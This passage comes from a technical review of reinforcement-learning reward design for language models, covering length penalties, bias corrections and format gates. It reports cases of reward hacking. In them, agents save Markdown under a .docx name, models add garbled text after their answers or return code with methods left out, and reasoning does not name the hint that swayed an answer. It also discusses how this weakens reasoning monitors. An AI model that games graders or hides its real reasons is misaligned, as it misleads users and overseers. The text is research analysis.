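| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

A score on the fixed set depends only on the two rewards and the responses in the set. These are the same in every row, so the score is too.

Confidence falls in the third row, whereas it rose in the experiment. It rises if $\rho_c$ is changed to −0.5, which may be more realistic, since longer responses have more room for doubt. The original reward then raises average confidence by 0.5 and the repaired one by 1. Both give confidence the same weight, but the original's reward for length also lowered confidence, and the repair removed that effect. If something similar happened in the experiment, it would help explain why confidence stayed level without a length penalty and rose with one.

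The proof shows that such cases exist but not that they are common, so a test on fixed responses may still be useful in practice. It also relies on test responses that differ from what the starting policy writes. If the test responses come from the starting policy, developers can estimate the outcome of training by weighting each one by $\exp(R/\beta)$, which approximates how training changes its probability. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes.

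Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects the trained policy in the same way as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Subtracting a bias often changes the spread of the scores too. GRPO avoids much of this problem because it divides rewards by their standard deviation.

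### Testing the trained policy

A second theorem shows that measuring the trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by how quality and the other traits change, so anyone who has measured those changes can look up the outcome. The theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to measure.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a policy briefly on the repaired reward, or having it write several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. Developers should then report correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They should repeat this with at least two starting policies, since the starting policy alone decided the outcome in the proof.

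Nobody can measure true quality directly, and a judge that follows the same criteria as the reward may share its faults. The list of traits is also never complete, so Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a thorough test supports only a claim of "no substitution within the measured panel".

When a correction lowers quality, they suggest repeating the test with weaker versions of it. If a half-strength correction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no strength improves quality, the supposed bias probably reflected real differences in quality, as length does when a longer answer is more complete.

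### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then checked 30 published works on removing biases from preference training. None reported enough to establish a clean success. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own re-test. Twelve showed that the trained policy had improved but did not report changes across a stated list of other traits. The remaining 13 did not measure the trained policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, which a length penalty is likely to change.

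Many of the 12 repairs may well be clean successes whose authors had no reason to measure confidence, but the experiment's main side effect would have gone unnoticed in all of them.

For the re-test, the researchers used two methods to correct a reward model's scores without retraining the policy. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to the scores as a function of length and subtracts it. The other comes from *One Bias After Another*, which shares several authors with *Reward Bias Substitution*. The researchers applied the methods to five reward models and used the corrected scores to pick the best of several responses.

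By the usual measure the curve worked very well. On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure, like the one for *ODIN*, pools responses to different prompts. A small example shows how much this can hide:

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 |
| A | 200 | 1 |
| B | 300 | 4 |
| B | 400 | 2 |

Across all four responses, the correlation between length and score is zero. But on each prompt the shorter response scores two points higher, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to write shorter responses.

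The re-test found this kind of mismatch. Among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, all four of the newer reward models gave longer ones lower scores after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On grade-school mathematics, all five corrected models instead favoured longer responses.

The effect on the selected responses was mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and mathematics accuracy dropped by 3.6 points in one case. Two of the declines were too large to attribute to noise. The correction from *One Bias After Another* still improved quality for four of the five reward models, so these methods can help, even though the pooled correlation poorly predicts when they will.

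### Length and agreement with the user

Like confidence, a model's tendency to side with the user can vary with response length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for differences between models and posts. When the researchers asked the models for only a verdict, the verdict had no reliable connection with length.

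At roughly four characters per token, the difference is about 30 tokens. A penalty of $\lambda = 8$ would favor the agreeable response by about 2.5 points, so one might expect a length penalty to make a model more sycophantic.

In the training runs, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model switched its answer to agree with a user. Abandoning a factual answer is a different behaviour from siding with someone in a personal dispute. The result also shows that a length penalty won't necessarily change a trait that correlates with length. The effect depends on how much the reward model rewards the trait and how the policy's own responses vary, so developers can find out only by training a policy and measuring it.

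## Shortcuts, refusals and stated reasons after training with a length penalty

The length penalty that made a chat model overconfident applied to both correct and incorrect responses. In early 2026, two researchers spent two weeks looking for side effects of a length penalty with a correctness gate, meaning that it applied only to correct answers. They trained small models on mathematics, then tested them on proofreading, programming, harmful requests and honesty about their reasons.

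### The reward and its effect on accuracy

The reward came from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*:

$$R = \text{correct} \cdot \big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{L - \mu}{s}$$

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, $L$ is the response's length, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct responses to the same problem. So $z$ measures how long a response is relative to those correct responses, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct response earns 0.80 if its length is average, 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. No correct response earns less than 0.60, and every wrong one earns 0.

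Both pairs of researchers compared each response with the average of the others in its group and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When Arora and Zanette restored the division, length and accuracy both fell sharply. They attribute this to the division making even a weak penalty strong in groups where every answer is correct.

Even without the division, a strong penalty cost accuracy. These are Arora and Zanette's results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after 100 training steps, all of them on mathematics:

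| Benchmark | Tokens, $\alpha = 0$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 0$ | Tokens, $\alpha = 0.4$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,271 | 92.6% | 133 | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 3,416 | 92.7% | 1,678 | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 11,800 | 54.1% | 8,798 | 49.9% |
| Logical Deduction | 3,411 | 82.2% | 1,627 | 77.7% |
| CommonSenseQA | 623 | 66.2% | 415 | 65.3% |

A gate gives short wrong answers no reward, but the policy can still increase its expected reward by giving shorter answers that are less often correct. Suppose it is right 93% of the time at average length and 84% of the time at one standard deviation shorter, and a correct answer receives a reward of 0.80 at average length and 0.89 at the shorter length. The expected rewards are 0.93 × 0.80 = 0.744 and 0.84 × 0.89 = 0.748, so the shorter, less reliable method scores slightly higher.

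The model also wrote less on the non-mathematical tasks in the last two rows of the table. A 1.5-billion-parameter version lost much more accuracy on Logical Deduction, scoring 39.0% without the penalty and 24.1% with it. A policy that learns to be brief when a program checks its answers will also be brief on tasks without a checker, and the two researchers wanted to know what it would leave out.

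The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 2,400 mathematics prompts published by Arora and Zanette, and also tested the models Arora and Zanette had trained. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not fall substantially during training, though they sampled only one answer per problem each time they measured it.

### Checking paragraphs instead of words

For the proofreading test, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one, "independant". Before training, the model recited the text word by word, checked each word, and gave the right count in 94% of attempts. After 100 steps with $\alpha = 0.4$, it was right in 84%.

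In half of the failures, the trained model went through the text one paragraph at a time and reported no mistakes. It chose this method at the start of its reasoning, before it had written anything to shorten, so the penalty had changed the model's plan as well as its wording. When the researchers told the model to think step by step, it went back to checking every word.

With about 100 attempts per model, a gap of ten percentage points would arise by chance roughly one time in 45. The result also comes from one text with one mistake. The baseline is the model before any training, so some of the change could come from the mathematics training itself. A run with $\alpha = 0$ would have shown whether it did.

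### Code that stops early

The programming test did include such a run. The task, from a code refactoring benchmark, was to turn a class method into a standalone function, update any code that used the method, and return the complete program. The researchers sampled 50 attempts at each problem from the original model, a model trained without a penalty, and their most compressed model, which had trained for 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$ and another 60 at $\alpha = 0.6$.

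On two of the problems, the compressed model's success rate dropped sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but it often stopped just before the place where the old method had been and left out every method after that point.

None of the missing methods needed changes. The researchers suspected this mattered, so they reordered the class to put a method that did need editing after the old one. The model's performance recovered completely, because it had been skipping only text it would have copied unchanged.

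The researchers consider this mild laziness because the model did the essential part of the task. That seems generous, since the prompt asked for the full code and a programmer who pasted the result over the original file would lose working methods. Returning only the changed lines, labeled as such, would have saved as many tokens without that risk.

Training had not taught the model that completeness mattered. The mathematics checker checked only the final answer, so the model could raise its reward by dropping any text the answer didn't depend on. The correctness gate protected only the parts of a response that affected the checker's verdict, and mathematics problems have no equivalent of copied code.

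The researchers also had a language model check whether the reasoning behind these attempts showed that methods would be left out. None of it included a plan to omit them, so a developer monitoring the reasoning would have missed the problem. A developer who ran the code or counted the methods would have found it.

### Terser refusals, and little change in ordinary chat

The researchers expected a length penalty to make models refuse more curtly and comply more often without a caveat, since both save words. They tested this on 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception. A language model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals that gave reasons, and hard refusals that were short and strict.

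Only the first prediction held. In all three models the researchers tested, hard refusals became more common and soft refusals less common. Based on the researchers' error estimates, hard refusals rose by about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the DeepSeek model and 3 for Nemotron, compared with training at $\alpha = 0$. Compliance changed only slightly, and the direction varied by model.

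So the models lost explanations but did not become generally more willing to help with fraud. The explanations still have some value, because someone with a legitimate reason for asking, such as a bank employee writing a warning for customers, learns more from a refusal that includes one.

The researchers also tested whether the penalty affected answers to everyday requests. They had a language model compare answers from Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty, using 100 prompts from WildBench, a collection of real chat conversations. The two sets of answers were very similar on all four criteria: confident falsehoods, confused or contradictory reasoning, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information.

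This doesn't contradict the finding of overconfidence in a chat model. That experiment penalized every response and measured how well stated confidence matched accuracy, which the WildBench comparison did not measure. A hundred prompts are also too few to detect anything but a fairly large change.

### Whether a model admits using a hint

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the text reflects what led to the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons such monitoring may become less useful, because the penalties reward models for compressing their reasoning.

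Researchers usually test this with a hint. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, then answers it again with a line added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it. Researchers then check whether its written reasoning cites the hint as a basis for the answer. The model's faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning cites the hint in this way.

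The researchers ran the test on 5,000 questions with several kinds of hint. In both models they had trained, the rate of mentioning the hint rose with the strength of the length penalty and with the number of training steps. The increase was roughly linear in how much a model had shortened its answers on MATH-500. One would expect a length penalty to have the opposite effect, since mentioning the hint takes words.

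For the most heavily penalized version of Qwen, about 41% of the increase in faithfulness can be explained by training making short answers more common, since the original model's short answers were already more faithful. The researchers estimated this share by taking the original model's faithfulness rate at each length and calculating what its overall rate would be if its answers were as short as the trained model's. The other 59% of the increase appeared between answers of the same length.

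They also asked the models directly. After each switched answer, a model read its own reasoning and answered separate questions about whether the hint had been a significant input and whether it could confirm that it had *not* relied on the hint. Small models often lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question, and asking both ways cancels this out. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely than the unpenalized one to report using it. This held even when it read the unpenalized model's reasoning instead of its own.

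Nobody has explained the increase. The penalty applied only to correct solutions of mathematics problems, which contain no hints, so training could not have directly rewarded admitting to the use of one. One possible explanation is backtracking, which the researchers measured by counting the word "wait". In a Qwen model trained without the penalty, answers with more backtracking were more often faithful than others of the same length. The researchers speculate that a model sometimes alternates between the right answer and the hinted one until it appeals to the hint to decide. But the penalty made backtracking rarer in mathematics and barely changed its overall rate in the hint test, so backtracking may not explain the increase.

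The rate can also mislead because it covers only answers that switched, and training can change which answers those are. Some answers switch by chance, and in those cases it is accurate to leave the hint out of the stated reasons. If the penalized model switched by chance less often, its rate would rise even if it were no more likely to mention the hint when the hint caused the switch.

### Why an earlier test found the opposite

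Arora and Zanette had run a similar test and found that faithfulness fell. Papernotes' *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, a summary of their paper, gives faithfulness scores of 0.622 for the original DeepSeek model, about 0.5 after training with $\alpha = 0.1$, and 0.301 for a conventional model without long reasoning. These figures may be unreliable, because the summary puts the original model's accuracy on AIME 2024 at about 30%, while Arora and Zanette's table has 56.3%. The direction of the result is more certain, since the two researchers describe it the same way and reproduced most of it.

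The main difference is what counts as an admission. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later researchers used a language model to judge whether the reasoning said that the answer depended on the hint. Suppose a model writes that the professor thinks the answer is A but that it must work the question out for itself, and then answers A. The keyword search counts this as faithful, but the stricter test doesn't. The stricter test is right if the hint caused the switch to A, because the written reasoning then contradicts the real reason for the answer.

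The two measures can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical set of 100 switched answers, 62 mention the hint but only 20 include a statement that the answer relies on it. After training, 50 mention it and 30 include that statement, so the keyword score falls from 0.62 to 0.50 while the stricter score rises from 0.20 to 0.30. In this example, training mostly removed mentions of the hint that came with no statement of reliance, which a length penalty would naturally remove.

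The later researchers applied their stricter measure to Arora and Zanette's own trained models, and faithfulness again rose with the penalty. They then switched to counting mentions and reproduced the earlier figures, within the margin of error, for all but one of the models, but only after trying the hint in different places. The rates differed considerably depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt. In their own experiments, they had put it in the middle of the question, where it changed the most answers. Placement therefore explains much of the difference in size between the two sets of figures, and the definition of an admission seems to explain the difference in direction.

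The stricter measure is better for judging whether a model is honest about its reasons. A monitor looking for suspicious influences may need only a mention, because the word "professor" is enough to prompt a closer look. Arora and Zanette's finding is therefore still a concern for monitoring. Papernotes also reports that with their penalty, a model checked its work 1.2 times per answer, down from 4.6, and explored another approach 2.1 times, down from 26.3. Shorter answers have less room for either, but exploration fell by 92%, far more than length did in any of the mathematics results above except GSM8K.

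The later researchers concluded that they had found no critically bad side effect. That is a fair reading of their results, though the models were small and several tests used only 50 or 100 attempts. They also could not shorten Qwen's output below about 15% of its original length without damaging its abilities. In all versions of the model, faithfulness peaked at a certain answer length and was lower for shorter answers, so a stronger penalty might reverse the trend.

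### Asking for brevity instead of rewarding it

Developers can also tell a model to be brief, but this did not work on the DeepSeek models of early 2025. When Arora and Zanette asked the 7-billion-parameter model to answer MATH-500 problems in fewer than 256 tokens, it used 3,435 on average, compared with 3,815 when they allowed 4,096.

Newer models follow such instructions closely enough to cause damage. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, and added a length limit to the system prompt of its programming agent, Claude Code. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final response, unless the task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had tested the change for several weeks and seen no decline in any of its evaluations.

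Users were already complaining about Claude Code, partly because of two earlier changes meant to reduce waiting. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a separate change contained a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning from some sessions. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. The length limit had lowered performance on one of these evaluations by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

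Anthropic says the limit did harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, but doesn't explain how. Judging by the wording, the limit may have left agents with less room to plan on difficult tasks, where planning matters most. The exception for tasks that need more detail covered only the final response, so the text between tool calls, which an agent may use to plan its next step, was still limited to 25 words.

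As in the reward experiments, a first round of tests missed the harm from brevity and a broader one found it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes these instructions, and gradually releases any change that might reduce the model's abilities. But an instruction is much easier to undo than a trained habit. Anthropic removed this one after four days without retraining, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who said that instructions to be brief were still there afterwards.

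## Format gates and other limits on the form of an answer

Besides penalizing length, developers can control a response's form by requiring a final answer in a marked place, a file that opens, or a response that stops once the answer is complete. A program can usually check these requirements exactly, so they are harder to game than a reward model's score, but a response can meet them and still be a bad answer.

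### A gate and a bonus

A format gate multiplies the rest of the reward by $G$, which is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 if it doesn't:

$$R = G\,(Q - \lambda L)$$

A format bonus instead adds a fixed amount $b$ for the right form:

$$R = Q - \lambda L + bG$$

The table compares them for a length penalty of 0.2 per 1,000 tokens and a bonus of 1.

| Response | Tokens | Reward with a bonus | Reward with a gate |
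|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right form | 1,000 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct, wrong form | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Wrong, right form | 100 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Wrong, wrong form | 100 | −0.02 | 0 |

With the bonus, a 100-token wrong guess in the right format earns more than a correct solution with a missing tag. According to *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, the format reward climbs to its maximum when the problems are too hard for the model. Accuracy stays near zero, but the rising total reward looks like progress. Verma's remedy is to multiply the accuracy reward by the format score instead of adding the two.

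Under GRPO, the format bonus does less lasting damage than this suggests. Once every response in a group has the right form, the bonus adds the same amount to each reward, and subtracting the group's average removes it. The bonus still inflates the reward curve, but a developer can detect this by tracking accuracy separately.

The last two rows of the table show a flaw in the gate. A wrong answer in the right format scores −0.02, while one in the wrong format scores 0. A policy that is likely to answer wrongly can therefore score higher by leaving out a tag, and GRPO magnifies even this small gap when every answer in the group is wrong. Cursor's model learned to make invalid tool calls for a similar reason. Developers can avoid the problem by giving malformed responses a fixed reward lower than any well-formed response can get, or by applying the length penalty only to correct answers.

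### Garbled text after the answer

The most direct test of a format rule is in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026), a report from Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group on a trillion-parameter model for mathematics. The researchers started from a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet imitated worked solutions. They then compared two format rules on a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model.

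The loose rule required only that the model put its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, and allowed anything after that. The strict rule also required an answer between its own pair of tags, with the stop token immediately after the closing tag.

Under the loose rule, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model gave its answer and then continued with endless garbled text. Under the strict rule, the model learned to stop, and the researchers used this rule in every later stage of training.

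The loss function is a more likely cause of the growth than the loose format, which Tang and colleagues say the model exploited. The reward stayed flat, so the garbled text earned the model nothing. In the first stage of their training, the loss is summed over all the tokens in a response and not divided by its length. When a response succeeds, every token in it becomes more probable, including any garbled ones after the answer, and a long response changes the model more than a short one. The researchers chose this loss to encourage long reasoning. In a separate comparison, dividing each response's loss by its length kept responses from growing.

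The strict rule works even if the loss is the cause, because trailing text now turns a success into a failure. The paper defines the reward as a sum, with 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the right form, but describes the strict rule as giving credit only to responses that end properly. Together, these mean that a response that doesn't stop earns 0, a well-formed wrong answer earns 1 and a well-formed correct one earns 2. Running on after a correct answer therefore loses 2 points. A length penalty of 0.2 per 1,000 tokens would subtract that much only after 10,000 tokens of garbled text.

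The two rules differ in both the answer tags and the requirement to stop, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. The requirement to stop probably mattered more, since answer tags alone would still allow text after the answer.

The strict rule did not constrain the text inside the tags. Tang and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on its first attempt, a pattern they call length inertia. Raising the length cap from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely raised the reward.

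To shorten the reasoning, the researchers collected the shortest correct solution the trained model had found for each problem, had the model cut redundant passages, and retrained the base model on the results. They then switched to the loss that divides by length. After the retraining, the trillion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 89.1% to 92.3%, so much of the removed text was apparently unnecessary.

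### Word documents that Word could not open

A format check can also cover something the user needs. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes agents that do office work. An agent reads company files, runs scripts and produces a document such as a spreadsheet or a report. A language model then scores the document from 0 to 1 against a hidden rubric, typically with about ten criteria.

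When a task called for a Word document, an agent could save Markdown text under a name ending in ".docx". The result was not a valid Word file, but the grader read the text and gave credit for the criteria it met. Building a real Word file takes more work and can fail, so faking one was an easier way to get partial credit.

The researchers added a program that checks each file before the grader sees it. If the required file is missing or malformed, the reward is zero:

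$$R = G_{\text{file}} \cdot R_{\text{rubric}}$$

They compared training with and without the check on a small open model, Gemma4-E4B-IT. Without the check, the reward collapsed after step 40 and the policy's entropy, the randomness of its token choices, rose sharply. With it, entropy stayed stable and the reward rose steadily.

Reward hacking usually raises an agent's reward, at least for a while, but this agent's reward collapsed. Partial credit for broken files explains why an agent would produce more of them, but not why its reward then fell. Perhaps the grader scored such files inconsistently, and the noise destabilized training. The comparison is good evidence that the check kept training stable, but weaker evidence that it did so by stopping the agent from earning credit with broken files. Counting the broken files at each step would help settle this.

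Checking that a file opens measures part of the real quality of the work, because a file that opens is useful to the user. Answer tags mainly help the grader. The grader still has to judge the file's contents, so any weaknesses it has still affect the score.

### A gate on length when the right length is known

A format rule can also limit length. If developers know how long the output should be, the rule can catch missing text as well as padding. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to transcribe pages. Each page came with a reference transcription, so they knew the right length. Their reward has 34 terms. A length gate multiplies the seven that score content, and a separate penalty applies to output that is too long.

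For a page whose reference has 5,000 characters, their formulas give the following values if the output contains no runaway repetition:

| Output length in characters | Content credit kept | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 74% | 0 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 83% | 0.70 |
| 15,000 | 44% | 1.00 |
| 21,000 | 0% | 1.00 |

A short output loses some of its content score but always keeps at least 30% of it, and there is no direct penalty for being short. Rangapur and colleagues explain that such a penalty could give an empty output a higher reward than a transcription of half the page. They don't give an example, but this could happen if the penalty were zero for an empty output because there was nothing to measure. The empty output would then score 0, while half a page with a content score of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.5 would score −0.1. The gate avoids this because it multiplies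 the content score, so a positive score stays positive.

Before training, the researchers tested each term of the reward on constructed answers and found several faults that would have rewarded a model for giving up early. Some terms returned a middle score when they had nothing to compare, so an empty answer received a quarter of the total. A check on reading order gave an empty output full marks because nothing in it was out of order. A penalty that applied only to unfinished tables would have favored leaving a table out over cutting it short, so the researchers extended the penalty to missing rows.

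A policy can exploit even a reasonable penalty on formatting. In one run, the researchers rescaled each reward term separately within the group, a method that had worked in mathematics with GDPO, and this gave the penalty for excess formatting as much influence as the main scores. The policy avoided the penalty by removing its formatting, and its formatting score collapsed.

### Tying the answer's length to the reasoning

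Open-ended requests have no reference length, so Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, compared the length of the reasoning with the length of the answer. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters at Tencent on a mixture of mathematics, science and general requests. For the general requests, a reward model gave scores from −5 to 5. Responses earned a format bonus of 0.5 for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate tags.

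During training on general requests, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning hardly changed in length. The format bonus did nothing to stop this, because padded and concise answers both satisfy the tag format.

The researchers then added two penalties, each with a weight of 2. The first depends on how many tokens longer the answer is than the reasoning. It is zero until the difference reaches 512 tokens, then grows steadily to 1 at 2,048. The second depends only on the answer's length. It subtracts 0.00025 per token once the answer exceeds 1,024 tokens, up to a maximum of 1.

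With the penalties, answers were shorter than before, and answers and reasoning grew together. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign of more deliberate thinking, but the penalty rewards longer reasoning whether or not it is useful. For a response with 300 tokens of reasoning and a 1,500-token answer, the two penalties together subtract 1.65. If the policy adds 688 tokens of reasoning, the difference between answer and reasoning length falls to 512 tokens and the total penalty to 0.75, so the response gains 0.90 by getting longer. Cutting the answer to 812 tokens would remove the whole 1.65, but the reward model may score the shorter answer lower.

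The researchers' own results give some reason to suspect padding. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on general requests, with the same penalties, both the reasoning and the answer began to grow sharply after about 50 steps. They saw this as reward hacking and stopped the run at about step 150. Growth was much more gradual when the training also included problems with checkable answers. Linking the lengths moved some of the growth from the answer to the reasoning, but the checkable problems seem to have done more to limit the total length.

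### A gate that opens gradually

The gates in *Ring-Zero* and the office-work experiments are either open or closed, but Verma used a graded gate for a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions with a search tool. The original reward added a correctness score and a bonus for basing the answer on retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and invalid actions. The correctness score was F1, calculated here from the words the answer shares with the reference answer.

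By step 1,000, the training reward was about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma writes that the agent had learned to search a lot, but the logs show only about one query per question. This is consistent with an agent that was limiting its tool calls and answering less accurately as a result. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when responses became too long for the length cap. Doubling the cap only delayed the collapse to step 1,416.

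The repaired reward is

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A$$

where $A$ is the sum of the other payments and penalties and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The factor $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. An agent can no longer earn anything for a wrong answer by looking well-sourced, and a partly correct answer still earns some of the extra reward.

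This gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so the model isn't penalized for a long search that ends in a wrong answer. The penalties also have to stay small, because if $A$ falls below about −1.37, a perfect answer gets a lower reward than a completely wrong one.

The evidence that the gate helps is suggestive at best. A version without the gate did not fail in training but performed worse, and a version with a fixed gate performed worst of the variants that Verma tested. The accuracy of the best gated agent is also uncertain. It was 30.8% in one evaluation and about 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset. This difference is larger than the drop in accuracy that the gate was meant to fix.

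### What the right form can hide

A format gate prevents gaming that changes the form of a response. It can withhold all credit when text follows the answer, the answer is missing, or a message contains more questions than allowed. The pharmacy-interview reward, by contrast, only lowered the score for extra questions.

Strict answer extraction can also block some lists of guesses. For mathematics, Verma recommends a parser that accepts a response only if it contains exactly one boxed answer. A looser parser that takes the last number in the text may pick up an intermediate result, or reward a model for scattering plausible numbers.

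The form of a response doesn't show whether its content is honest or useful. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, give an example from medical multiple-choice questions. The model had to reason between one pair of tags and answer between another. For a patient with itchy, watery eyes, it put a single sentence in the reasoning section, naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment, and then gave the letter of that option. The response had all the required tags but no reasoning. A length penalty would strengthen the incentive to respond this way, since a nearly empty reasoning section is the shortest way to pass the format gate.

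They penalize such responses by measuring how close the reasoning section is in meaning to stock phrases like "the correct answer is". A second penalty applies when the model writes too much before the reasoning section, which they had also seen it do. They report less reward hacking with these penalties, but the first already judges content, and a model might avoid it by restating the symptoms before giving the answer.

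Hedged answers also pass format gates easily. TikTok's rewriter produced a search query that named four things the user might want, and the query was still well-formed. The GLM model's answer, "a correct number between 0 and 10", fits inside any answer tags.

A correctness gate that uses F1 can still reward hedging, because a second guess can raise the F1 score, as it did with emotion words. Suppose Verma's agent considers Paris and Lyon equally likely, and one of them is right. The answer "Paris, Lyon" gets an F1 of 0.67, while naming one city gets 0.5 on average. The gate's factor is also higher for the pair, at 0.44 compared with an average of 0.37 for one city. An exact-match check would reject the pair, but it would also reject correct answers with slightly different wording.

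A format gate also cannot catch false confidence, because a confident wrong answer has the same form as a confident right one. A gate would therefore not have prevented the overconfidence that a length penalty caused in a chat model. Developers could use a format gate to require a stated probability with every answer, but they would need a separate reward to make that probability accurate.

### When nothing passes the gate

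If no response in a group passes, every reward is zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. One of Verma's runs on an arithmetic puzzle failed this way because a 256-token cap cut off every response before it reached an answer. In the final version, which had a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of responses were cut off and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. An earlier run earned exactly zero reward for 156 steps because the task was too hard.

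Strict format rules are riskiest at the start of training. Suppose a base model uses the required form in 1% of its responses, and a fifth of those are correct. In a group of eight responses, the chance that at least one is both well-formed and correct is about 1.6%. A gate that rewards only well-formed, correct answers would leave more than 98% of groups without any reward to learn from. If a well-formed wrong answer also gets some reward, 7.7% of groups contain a response worth reinforcing, and the policy can learn the form before it learns to answer well.

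A format gate can also hide an ability the model has. The *RLAR* models that scored zero on GSM8K put their answers in boxes, but the checker looked for hash signs. Accepting more formats would help there, as long as the checker still requires a clearly marked answer.

Verma's first remedy is a short round of supervised training on worked examples, which teaches the form before any reward depends on it. For agents, Verma also recommends keeping some reward terms outside the correctness gate. Penalties for invalid or unsafe actions should always apply, and an agent should get credit for partial progress that a program can confirm, such as filling in a web form with the right values. Rewards for efficiency should wait until the agent has succeeded or made confirmed progress, so it can't earn them by stopping early.

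The bonus inside *Ring-Zero*'s gate similarly rewards a model for finishing in the right form, even if it can't yet solve the problems.
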